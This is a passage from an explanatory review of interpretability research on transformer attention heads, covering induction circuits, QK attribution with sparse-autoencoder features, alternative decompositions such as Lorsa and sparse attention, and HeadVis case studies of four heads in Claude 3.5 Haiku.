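When the signal has several parts of different strength, the heads learn them one after another. Some heads never specialise, and their outputs add noise to the average. Sagitova and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax is generally not the best choice in this setting, because a useless head cannot turn off its output. One alternative they examine adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, much like the extra score in gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash.

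Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, reach a related conclusion for attention-only models with many layers that train on real text. Early in training, the weights of every layer have approximately the same form, which depends on simple statistics such as which words follow one another and which occur in the same contexts. The layers begin to do different work only later. The theory also gives an order in which the parts of a layer develop. After *s* steps at learning rate η, the leading terms grow as follows:

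| Weights | Growth | At *sη* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Final output matrix | *sη* | 0.02 |
| Value matrices | (*sη*)²/2 | 0.0002 |
| Query-key matrices | (*sη*)⁴/8 | 0.00000002 |

These factors multiply different statistics, so only their growth is comparable. They imply that a model first learns which word tends to follow which, then what to copy from context, and then where to attend. A model would have to learn a composed circuit even later, because the circuit depends on precise attention in two layers.

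The theorem applies only if the number of layers is at most a quarter of the square root of the text length, so a 32-layer model would need training texts of at least 16,384 tokens. It also covers only a short initial period of training, although Im and colleagues report that trained weights continue to resemble the predicted form after that.

### From small models to large ones

The two-head induction motif has the strongest evidence of generality. Researchers first described it in two-layer models, and Saanum and colleagues found that all seven models they tested, with up to 3 billion parameters, depend on induction heads with help from earlier heads. Oskin's measurements in Mistral-7B are also consistent with this motif. Attention to the token after a repeated token more than doubled when the token before the repeated token also matched. This would be expected if the attending head had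 information about the wider context, but Oskin did not test whether earlier heads supply that information.

The indirect-object circuit is a weaker basis for generalising. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M are similar in size, yet their circuits change from one sentence to the next for different reasons, so there is little reason to expect the same arrangement of heads in a model a thousand times larger. In the ACC++ traces, the number of nodes hardly rises between GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, so tracing may remain manageable in larger models. But the share of signals with a passing description falls by half, and three models are too few to tell whether size is the cause.

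Newer designs also restrict where composed circuits can form. In MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a previous-token head could be in any layer, because it reads only one token back. An induction head that attends directly to a match thousands of tokens earlier would have to be in one of the ten layers that read the whole text. Local layers could relay some of the information, but only up to 128 tokens at a time. Researchers could test this in any open model of this kind by repeating a random sequence at increasing distances and recording which layers contain heads that attend to the earlier copy.

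## Explaining why a head attends by splitting its scores into features

Franco and colleagues could trace which signals from earlier components influenced a head's attention, but they had to find a description for each signal afterwards. Other researchers start with directions that already have descriptions and calculate how much each pair adds to a head's attention score. This can show, for instance, that a head attended to a word because the head's query favoured names and the word was a name.

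### Sparse autoencoders

The described directions usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites one of the model's vectors as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x = \sum_m f_m u_m + b + \varepsilon$$

Each direction $u_m$ is a feature, and its activation $f_m$ is zero or positive. The vector $b$ is the same for every token, and the error ε is the part of *x* that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and feature activity, so nearly all the activations are zero for any one token. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is most active and label it, for example as "name of an aunt or uncle". An explanation in terms of features depends on how accurate these labels are, and it leaves out whatever is in the error.

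### From one score to a table of feature pairs

Before scaling, a head's score for attending from position *i* to position *j* is $x_i\Omega x_j^{\top}$, with $\Omega = W_QW_K^{\top}$. The score is bilinear, so when both vectors are sums, it splits into one term for every pair of parts. Splitting each vector into a token and an earlier head's output gave the four terms used to define composition. Splitting both into features gives

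$$x_i\,\Omega\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\; u_m\Omega u_n^{\top} \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon .$$

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call this QK attribution in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The factor $u_m\Omega u_n^{\top}$ depends only on the model's weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats it as a fixed potential for attention, which the activations on a particular text scale up or down. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort them by size and start with the largest.

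Suppose a text has mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and has just reached "Aunt Mary" again. The table breaks down a head's score for attending from the second "Mary" to "Sue". All the numbers are invented, and the activations are in brackets.

| Feature in the query | "Follows Mary" in the key (1) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" in the key (3) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 3 × 0.05 = 0.3 |
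| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 1 × −0.1 = −0.1 | 1 × 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |

The four pairs add up to 5.0. If the terms with *b* add 0.6 and the terms with errors add 0.4, the score is 6.0. Two separate matches lead the head to attend to "Sue", which followed "Mary" earlier and is part of an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues found these two matches, without strong cross terms, when they gave a similar sentence to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, where they work. The real table also had other contributions, including one that paired the constant part of the query with general name features. This suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current word is.

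### What frozen attention leaves out

Kamath and colleagues developed the method to fill a gap in attribution graphs, which Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced earlier in 2025. An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model reached one prediction. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the score of the predicted token, and each link gives the direct effect of one node on another.

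Researchers draw the graph by replacing the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a block's output from its input. They also record the attention weights and treat them as constants. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this removes the softmax from the calculation but keeps the OV matrices. The normalisation steps are also frozen, so every link is a linear effect that researchers can calculate directly.

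A graph with frozen attention can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why a head attended there. Kamath and colleagues say this made the graphs useless for many prompts. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, the hard step is choosing which option to attend to, and copying its letter is easy.

The older graphs also did not show which heads carried a link. Suppose two features are five layers apart in a model with 12 heads per layer. At each layer, the information can pass through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream, so there are 13⁵ = 371,293 routes, even before counting the positions it could visit on the way. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and linking only features in adjacent layers. Any attention on a link then passes through a single layer, and they can calculate each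 head's share, which they call its head loading. For a feature *n* at position *j* and a feature *m* one layer later at position *i*, the loading of head *h* is

$$a^{h}_{ij}\; f_n(j)\, f_m(i)\; \big(u_n W^h_V W^h_O\big)\cdot u_m .$$

The attention weight $a^h_{ij}$ is only one factor in this product. A head can attend strongly to a word and still have a loading near zero if its OV circuit does not turn feature *n* into anything resembling feature *m*. Researchers therefore use the loadings to find the heads that matter for a link, then use QK attribution to explain why those heads attended where they did.

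In this version, the links now pass through the real feed-forward blocks, which are not linear, so an attribution may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues had also tried to decompose the attention layers, but the errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graph.

### "Aunt Sally"

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The older attribution graph had a strong link from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model copied the word. Head loadings showed that a small set of heads carried this link, and QK attribution indicated that these heads matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

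The position of "Sally" must therefore already have held the information that this was an aunt's name. Another group of heads had brought it there from the first "Aunt". These heads do the same job as the previous-token head in the textbook induction circuit. That head attends purely by position, but in Haiku the scores of these heads came mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding a name" features in the key. These features alone do not explain how each name would attend to the nearest title, as it should, in a text with several titled names. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for later work.

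To test this explanation, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and turned down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in those heads' QK circuits. The OV circuits still received the original vectors. After this change, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

This is good evidence that the features guide attention, because the experiment changed nothing else about what the heads could copy. It is weaker evidence about individual heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect they had to change so many heads because later ones start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, a form of self-repair. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many.

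### The multiple-choice answer

In another test, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered "B". The older graph linked the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer, but did not show why the heads had attended to that option.

According to QK attribution, these heads attended to the correct answer mainly because of "correct answer" features in the key. These features matched the constant part of the query, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. The match was stronger when other features in the query indicated that a multiple-choice answer should come next. Kamath and colleagues then turned the "correct answer" features down on the tokens of option B, both alone and while turning them up on option A or C. They report that the results support this mechanism.

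This explanation leaves open how the model marks 1945 as correct, which must happen before a head can attend to the mark. In the graph, features for 1945 as the end of the war appeared to combine with features for the end of the war in the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace this further because error terms obscured the inputs from other words. They also warn that a head may do other things on other prompts, so its role in this quiz does not show what an answer-selection head does on ordinary text.

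### Checking a banana without naming its colour

When asked to answer yes or no to whether bananas are yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and when "yellow" is replaced with "red", it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by working out that bananas are yellow and then comparing this with the colour in the prompt.

Kamath and colleagues traced "Yes" to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from the word "banana", and the features supplying that input were much the same in the two cases, but different heads carried the information. They call the two sets concordance heads and discordance heads.

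| Colour in the query, "banana" in the key | Score in concordance heads | Score in discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Raised | Lowered |
| Red | Lowered | Raised |

A concordance head attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and its OV circuit writes a signal that the property is plausible. A discordance head attends when the colour does not fit and writes a signal that the statement is discordant. Both heads make the comparison in the attention score itself.

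The intervention supports this account. On the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues turned down one "yellow" feature and turned up one "red" feature in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger adjustment than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, while one strong sign of a mismatch is enough for the model to reject it.

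The same heads seem to check sums. When Haiku was asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the heads paired a feature for numbers five apart with the "5" in the question. When the question had a "6" instead, the pairing counted against the statement. Here too, Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first computed the sum.

That negative finding is weaker than the intervention result, because an error term could contain the missing step. The experiment indicates that Haiku does not need to produce "yellow" as a separate intermediate answer. The model must still have stored the link between bananas and yellow somewhere, either in the vector at "banana" or in the heads' matrices, because otherwise the two words could not match.

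### What a table of feature pairs cannot settle

QK attribution explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions. In the invented example, removing "name of an aunt or uncle" from the key at "Sue" lowers the score by 0.3 and 1.8, from 6.0 to 3.9. Suppose only one other token competes for attention. If it scores 5, the weight on "Sue" falls from 0.73 to 0.25, but if it scores 0, the weight falls only from 0.998 to 0.98. The table for "Sue" is identical in both cases, so it can't show on its own how much the feature changes the weight.

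Kamath and colleagues can calculate tables for the other positions, including the negative terms that keep a head from attending there. They cannot yet pick out the negative terms that matter automatically, so someone has to look for them.

Position also complicates splitting the score into pairs of features. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position. The score then becomes $x_i W_Q R_{i-j} W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}$, where the rotation $R_{i-j}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. A pair of features can add a lot to the score at one distance and little at another, and no feature in the residual stream represents this effect of distance. The split into pairs still works, but researchers have to recalculate it for each distance.

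The errors may be the most serious problem, because nobody can interpret them. A common measure of their importance in an attribution graph is the replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as the share of the input tokens' influence on the prediction that passes through no error nodes. A high score is reassuring about the graph as a whole, but the crucial step for a particular prompt can still be missing, as it was for the multiple-choice answer.

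### Other ways to split the score

Several other methods break attention into smaller parts, and they differ in which part they leave whole.

| Method | What it splits | What it leaves whole |
|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | The score, into pairs of features | The competition between positions |
| Contrastive covariance | The score, into properties chosen in advance | The rest of the score |
| Attention-output autoencoders | What the heads of a layer write | The attention patterns |
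| Multitoken transcoders | The information moved, and the mix of heads that moves it | The attention patterns |
| Low-rank sparse attention | Heads, into many that each write one direction | The QK circuits |
| Sparse-attention training | Nothing, but it removes most links between tokens | The remaining scores |

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without an autoencoder. They choose a property, such as belonging to the category that a question asks about, and collect keys that match the query in this property and keys that do not. They then multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, average the products within each group and subtract:

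$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q^{\top}k \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q^{\top}k \mid \text{no match}]$$

If the groups differ only in the chosen property, everything else cancels. A singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions that represent the property in queries and in keys, and shows how many there are.

Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct attend to the items of a requested category in a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, corresponded to a single direction. Swapping the components along these five directions between the keys of two items moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other, so the heads must also use something else.

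Another test assigned nine objects to lettered boxes and asked which box held one of them. Heads found the box partly by the order of the object-box pairs, which took two or three directions, and partly by the object's identity, which took nine or ten. Together these components occupy at most 13 of the 128 dimensions in a head. Swapping both moved most of the attention to another box, while swapping random components of the same size had a negligible effect.

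The method can also divide a token's score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. It needs no training, but it finds only the features the researcher chose to contrast. In small heads built as a test, it recovered the correct number of directions only when the head had enough dimensions to keep the two properties separate.

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) splits the score by the component that wrote each part of the residual stream. The method also needs no training, and it traces contributions back through heads and feed-forward blocks in a single run. On sentences like the Mary and John example, it ranked the correct name as the most important token for 97 per cent of prompts in GPT-2 Small. But one component can write many features at once, so the method shows which component part of a score came from, but not what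 that part represents.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also tried to learn features from the attention patterns themselves. In *Progress on Attention*, which they ask readers to treat as informal notes from a lab meeting, they trained separate encoders for queries and keys and allowed each query feature to interact only with its partner key feature. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" table, this would keep the 3.0 and the 1.8 and rule out the cross terms. When each feature was a single direction, they struggled to match the model's attention patterns with a reasonably small number of features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match they achieved, and adding more features did not help. They suspect that a head's matching rule often needs several directions at once, which agrees with the nine or ten that Lee and colleagues found for object identity.

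### Splitting what heads write

The other decompositions mostly concern the OV circuit. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one vector and trained an autoencoder on it. Each feature's vector has a section for every head, and the relative lengths of the sections estimate which heads write that feature.

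They tested the autoencoders by replacing the real output with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. The score is 100 per cent for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that harms prediction as much as deleting the output.

| Model and layer | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
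| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

A score of 75 per cent means that replacing the layer's attention output with its reconstruction still does a quarter of the damage that deleting the output would do, which is a lot for a single layer. People judged 30 features per layer to produce the last column. Kissane and colleagues also inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head in GPT-2 Small, and estimated that at least 90 per cent of the heads are polysemantic.

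An output feature shows what a layer wrote, but not why its heads attended where they did. Jermyn and colleagues added output features to attribution graphs and found them moderately useful, though less so than they had expected. Many resembled features already in the graphs or were easy to guess.

Jermyn and colleagues learned more from multitoken transcoders. These use an encoder to detect a feature at one position, a fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns to move it, and a decoder to write the result at another position, so a researcher can see both ends of the transfer. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s.

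They used this design to test whether a feature belongs to a single head. In an 18-layer model, transcoders that had to move each feature through one head usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and they more often connected words that seemed unrelated. This suggests that attention behaviours are commonly spread across heads, which would help explain why studying one head's map at a time so often fails. Some behaviours also seem to span layers, since an autoencoder trained on the values of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. But multitoken transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so even a perfect transcoder would not explain those patterns.

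*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) goes furthest in replacing the heads. He, Wang and colleagues train a substitute attention layer, called Lorsa, in which each head writes along a single direction. In every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 of these heads replace the original 32, and only 128 are active at each token.

Lorsa heads can be very specific. Given "36+62=", three of them together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. For Pythia-160M, another language model scored how well it could describe the Lorsa heads and the features of autoencoders of the same size. Of 24 comparisons, Lorsa did better in 6, worse in 3, and about the same in 15.

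Lorsa does not divide the QK circuits in the same way. Groups of 64 heads in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B share one full-sized QK circuit, because accuracy dropped markedly when He and colleagues made these circuits smaller. Most Lorsa heads also stayed inactive, and early attempts to find query or key composition between them failed. Lorsa describes precisely what moves between tokens, but a researcher still needs something like QK attribution to explain why a head attends to a particular token. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa heads with transcoders.

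### Training models to attend to fewer tokens

If an ordinary model's attention is too tangled to explain, one can retrain the model so that there is less of it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, put a gate on every attention link:

$$\text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O, \qquad P(g_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}}$$

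Each gate $g_{ij}$ is either 0 or 1. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss below a set limit. A head can also close all its gates, so it doesn't need an attention sink to do nothing.

| Model | Loss before | Loss limit afterwards | Attention links still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

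The GPT-2 experiments used texts of 64 tokens, so an average head kept fewer than ten links per text. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90 per cent of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model. On other tasks, the number of heads fell less, by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5, while the number of links fell by a factor of 5.4 to 97.

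Sparse attention also made attribution graphs easier to analyse. Draye and colleagues trained transcoders on both versions of GPT-2, with replacement scores above 80 per cent, and compared ten graphs. Accounting for 90 per cent of the effect of one feature on another took, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. Calculating these contributions for one graph took minutes instead of hours. When the task was to give the opposite of "large", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the information from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

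*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of this approach. After this extra training, the sparse GPT-2 predicts text almost as well as the original, but it may have learned to do so differently. The simpler circuits found in it therefore explain the retrained model and are only hypotheses about the original.

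## Four heads followed across a whole dataset

QK attribution can explain why a head attended to one word in one prompt, but not what the head does on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool that shows a head's behaviour across a broad dataset. The paper applies the tool to four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which range from easy to interpret to only partly understood.

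Researchers had reason to expect that a head first found on a narrow task would look different elsewhere. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, GPT-2's negative name movers lower the score of the right answer, which makes little sense within that task. *All's Fair in Love and Love* attributes this to copy suppression, a general behaviour in which a head lowers the probability of a word that the model would otherwise repeat from earlier in the text. The heads also suppress words that differ from the earlier one in capitalisation, number or tense.

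### What HeadVis adds to a heatmap

HeadVis plots every head as a point on a chart, using metrics the user selects. One metric is the induction score, a head's average attention weight from a repeated token to the token after its earlier occurrence. Heads at the extremes of a metric often do something interpretable, so the chart helps users quickly choose which heads to examine.

For the chosen head, the tool displays passages from the dataset and colours each token by the largest weight it gives to any other token. Hovering over a token shows where its attention goes. According to the public code repository for Anthropic's *headvis*, the passages come from every tenth of the head's range of activity, so the user sees weak cases as well as the strongest ones. When calculating the largest weights, the tool skips the first token, which is usually an attention sink.

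Older tools such as exBERT and AttentionViz also let users study heads across many texts, but HeadVis can explain individual links in terms of features. It runs QK attribution on any link the user picks, and OV attribution, which pairs features at the token the head reads with features in what the head writes. The ten million features come from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns one set of features for several layers.

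The open-source release contains the interface and a specification, but only outlines of the programs that run the model and collect the data. Users have to complete these programs, and Anthropic suggests asking Claude to do it. Attributions also require a trained dictionary of features for the model. Luger and colleagues note that the release omits two functions they used in the hardest case, namely entering a new sentence and ranking all heads by their attention on one pair of tokens. The repository has an outline for the first, which users would also have to complete. Anthropic does not maintain the code.

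The release calculates all its metrics from attention weights or from the scores used to compute them. A head with an ordinary attention pattern will therefore not stand out on the chart, however unusual its output is.

### A head that matches rhymes

In Haiku, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, as in the "A B C A" example, while middle-layer heads match more loosely. Luger and colleagues found heads that match words across languages, opposites, items at the same position in two lists, and family members such as "aunt" and "uncle".

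Another induction head matches rhymes. In one poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. QK attribution paired a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. OV attribution paired "the current token is a line break" with "predict a line break", so the head copies as in literal induction and differs only in matching more loosely.

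The head therefore predicts that the line will end after "gleam" because an earlier line ended after "dream". The rhyme is already in the text when the head acts, though the attention map alone might suggest that the head chooses rhyming words. The induction score does not capture this link because it counts only exact repetitions. Luger and colleagues also saw the same head copy text literally, and only this copying raises its score.

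### One head with three behaviours

To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track the length of the current line. Earlier research found an early-layer head in Haiku that helps with this. It attends from one line break to a previous one and computes the line's width, using information from character-counting heads in the layer before.

In HeadVis, the same head also attended between parts of numbers and words. Haiku's tokeniser splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head often attends from the second part to the first. Together with line breaks, these behaviours accounted for most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at. They are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it carries out several unrelated behaviours.

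They checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They collected the pairs of tokens for which the head wrote the longest vectors, then plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs for those pairs. Years, words and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three plots.

The clusters are weaker evidence than they look because, in an early layer, every "1" starts from nearly the same vector, so the keys for years would probably form a cluster whatever the head did with them. Luger and colleagues treat the plots as a source of hypotheses, since the directions with the most variation may not affect the attention scores. One could also count two behaviours instead of three, because in both years and long words the head attends from a later fragment to an earlier fragment of the same item.

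When Luger and colleagues tried different years in one fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. QK attribution had seemed to show that it covered every year from 1000 to 1999, because it paired a key feature for "1" with a query feature for the three digits that followed. The attention maps hadn't revealed the cutoff either. Investigators use both methods to explain links they have chosen to look at, and someone who examines the links for 1776 and 1914 has no reason to notice that the one for 1994 is weak. The exact cutoff may vary with the surrounding text.

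### An answer-selection head that does more than select answers

The third head picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages on which it was most active contained such a question. This is unsurprising, because multiple-choice questions are rare in ordinary text and a whole head is unlikely to serve only them.

The attention maps gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, which Luger and colleagues say is typical of middle layers. Principal component analysis did not help either, since the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. The researchers therefore examined attributions for a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In all three, the keys contained features for content that the model had marked as relevant, and the query contained features for being about to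 produce such content. The OV circuit then copied the attended content. Luger and colleagues suggest that the head helps the model repeat earlier material by identifying what the model is about to mention.

However, the features were completely different in the three cases. For example, the multiple-choice feature in the query is never active together with the sentiment feature in the key. The head could be carrying out one general behaviour or many separate behaviours that happen to have the same form.

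Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that gave similar keys. The closest ones also marked relevant content of some kind. They were almost at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream, so the key matrix had made them similar. The query features showed the same pattern. When the researchers ran this test on the line-width head with a feature for years, the closest matches were all about years.

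Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, give a reason to be cautious about this kind of evidence. Models pack many features into vectors with far fewer dimensions, so the weights can connect two features strongly even if they never interact on real text. The multiple-choice and sentiment features never occur together, so a strong match between them in the weights would have no use. Still, accidental matches should mostly be between unrelated features, whereas the matches Luger and colleagues found shared a theme.

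Their best guess is that the head has a single behaviour, but they are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and lack a description precise enough to be proved wrong. "Attends to relevant content" fits so many cases that a clear exception would be hard to find.

### A head that singles out the foreign city

The fourth head, also in a middle layer, attends mostly between places, people and teams. In one passage it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. This counts against the obvious guess that the head links things that belong together.

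Luger and colleagues then wrote their own sentences. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list. For a systematic test, they generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in a particular country when one is not. In 98 per cent of cases, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with no preference among the five would do this about 20 per cent of the time.

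The queries and keys show how the head does this. The researchers recorded the query for each country and the key for each city in short neutral phrases, and subtracted each group's average to remove what its members had in common. They then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for those in opposite directions.

| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
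|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | 0.17 |
| Country query and keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country query and keys of foreign cities | 0.01 |

The head's matrices turn a mild similarity between a country and its cities into strong opposition, and leave foreign cities about neutral. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. Suppose a head can attend only to five cities, and the four local ones score −3 while the foreign one scores 0. The foreign city then gets 0.83 of the weight and each local city gets 0.04, because the local scores are so low and not because anything in the query favours the foreign city.

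This pattern was much harder to recognise in ordinary text. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and in others it attended between places in the same region when none was the odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does, and that this part does not separate cleanly from the rest.

### How information about Zambia reached the word "a"

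One of the most confusing examples came from a text about a trip to Zambia. At "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head gave 0.87 of its attention to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

In the QK attribution, the pair of features that contributed most to the score was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key, so the vector at "a" held information about Zambia. Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names to test whether the mismatch between the two countries mattered.

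| Name in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |

They then looked for the source of the Zambian feature. The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian non-profit. The researchers ranked all of Haiku's heads by how much they attended from "a" to "chikumbuso". The top-ranked head's OV circuit wrote the same Zambian features that the later head's keys contained. The earlier head had copied information about Zambia to "a", and the later head's query at "Ivory" matched it there. This is key composition, the same kind of link that connects the two heads of an induction circuit.

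Neither head's attention map shows that Zambia is involved. The investigators needed attributions for both heads and a way to find the earlier one among the others.

The trace still has gaps. The median for other countries is less than a third of the 0.87 for Ivory Coast, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the attention. The direction is also reversed. In the test sentences a country attended to the foreign city, but here the foreign country does the attending. Luger and colleagues regard both directions as cases of one broader behaviour. They did not remove the earlier head's output from the later head's keys, which would have shown how much of the attention depended on that output.

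The other three cases have a similar limitation. The HeadVis case studies mostly change the text and observe the attention, without switching off any of the four heads, so they show what the heads respond to but not how much Haiku depends on them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a shift in the field from visualising heads to intervening on them.

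### Four obstacles to decomposing attention

Luger and colleagues want to divide attention layers into units that each do one thing. Transcoders already do this for feed-forward blocks, though imperfectly. The researchers name four obstacles to doing the same for attention.

Nobody knows what such units look like. Luger and colleagues expect them to resemble heads, so they study real heads as stand-ins. They have looked at only one link between two tokens at a time, which hides any rule that depends on tokens competing for attention. For example, a head could attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind if it is not, by giving the first kind higher scores. Heads that attend over long distances have also received little study.

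Polysemantic heads are another obstacle. The line-width head would be a good test case because it was about as clean an example as the team had found. A convincing decomposition would replace it with three heads that each have one behaviour and together reproduce the original's output. *Beyond Components* (2025) goes part of the way by splitting GPT-2's head 9.6, one of the name movers, into separate directions, one of which distinguishes people from actions. This shows that a single head can contain several functions, but not that each function would work as a separate head.

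Luger and colleagues also point out that a polysemantic head differs from a polysemantic neuron. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers need the output of other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies. A head can write information about years in one direction and information about line breaks in another, so later layers can distinguish them from its output alone.

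The four cases cannot show how common polysemantic heads are, because the researchers chose them as examples. Kissane and colleagues' estimate of at least 90 per cent covers only GPT-2 Small. Oskin's census of Mistral-7B does not establish how common they are either, because a head with one purpose can attend at many distances and so count as mixed.

The third obstacle is attention superposition, in which several heads share a behaviour that is hard to see in any one of them. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes one reason it might arise. A single head cannot separate phrases such as "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but two heads together can, as these invented numbers show.

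| | Weight on "keep" from "in" | Weight on "keep" from "at" | Adds to "mind" at full weight | Adds to "bay" at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

After "keep in", the heads together add 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to "mind" and −1 + 1 = 0 to "bay". After "keep at", they add 0 to "mind" and 1.5 to "bay". Both heads attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and only their combined output separates the phrases. With two phrases, each head could handle one, but sharing becomes useful when there are more such phrases than heads.

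Luger and colleagues suspect that real models do something like this, but say they have no confirmed example in a real large language model. The nearest candidate may be in Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, who studied a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into many simple pieces, training the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any given text. For the query matrices of one layer, the split is

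$$q^h_i = \sum_c (x_i \cdot v_c)\, u^h_c .$$

Each piece *c* reads one number, $x_i \cdot v_c$, from the residual stream. Every head *h* in the layer multiplies that number by its own vector $u^h_c$, so one piece can affect several heads at once.

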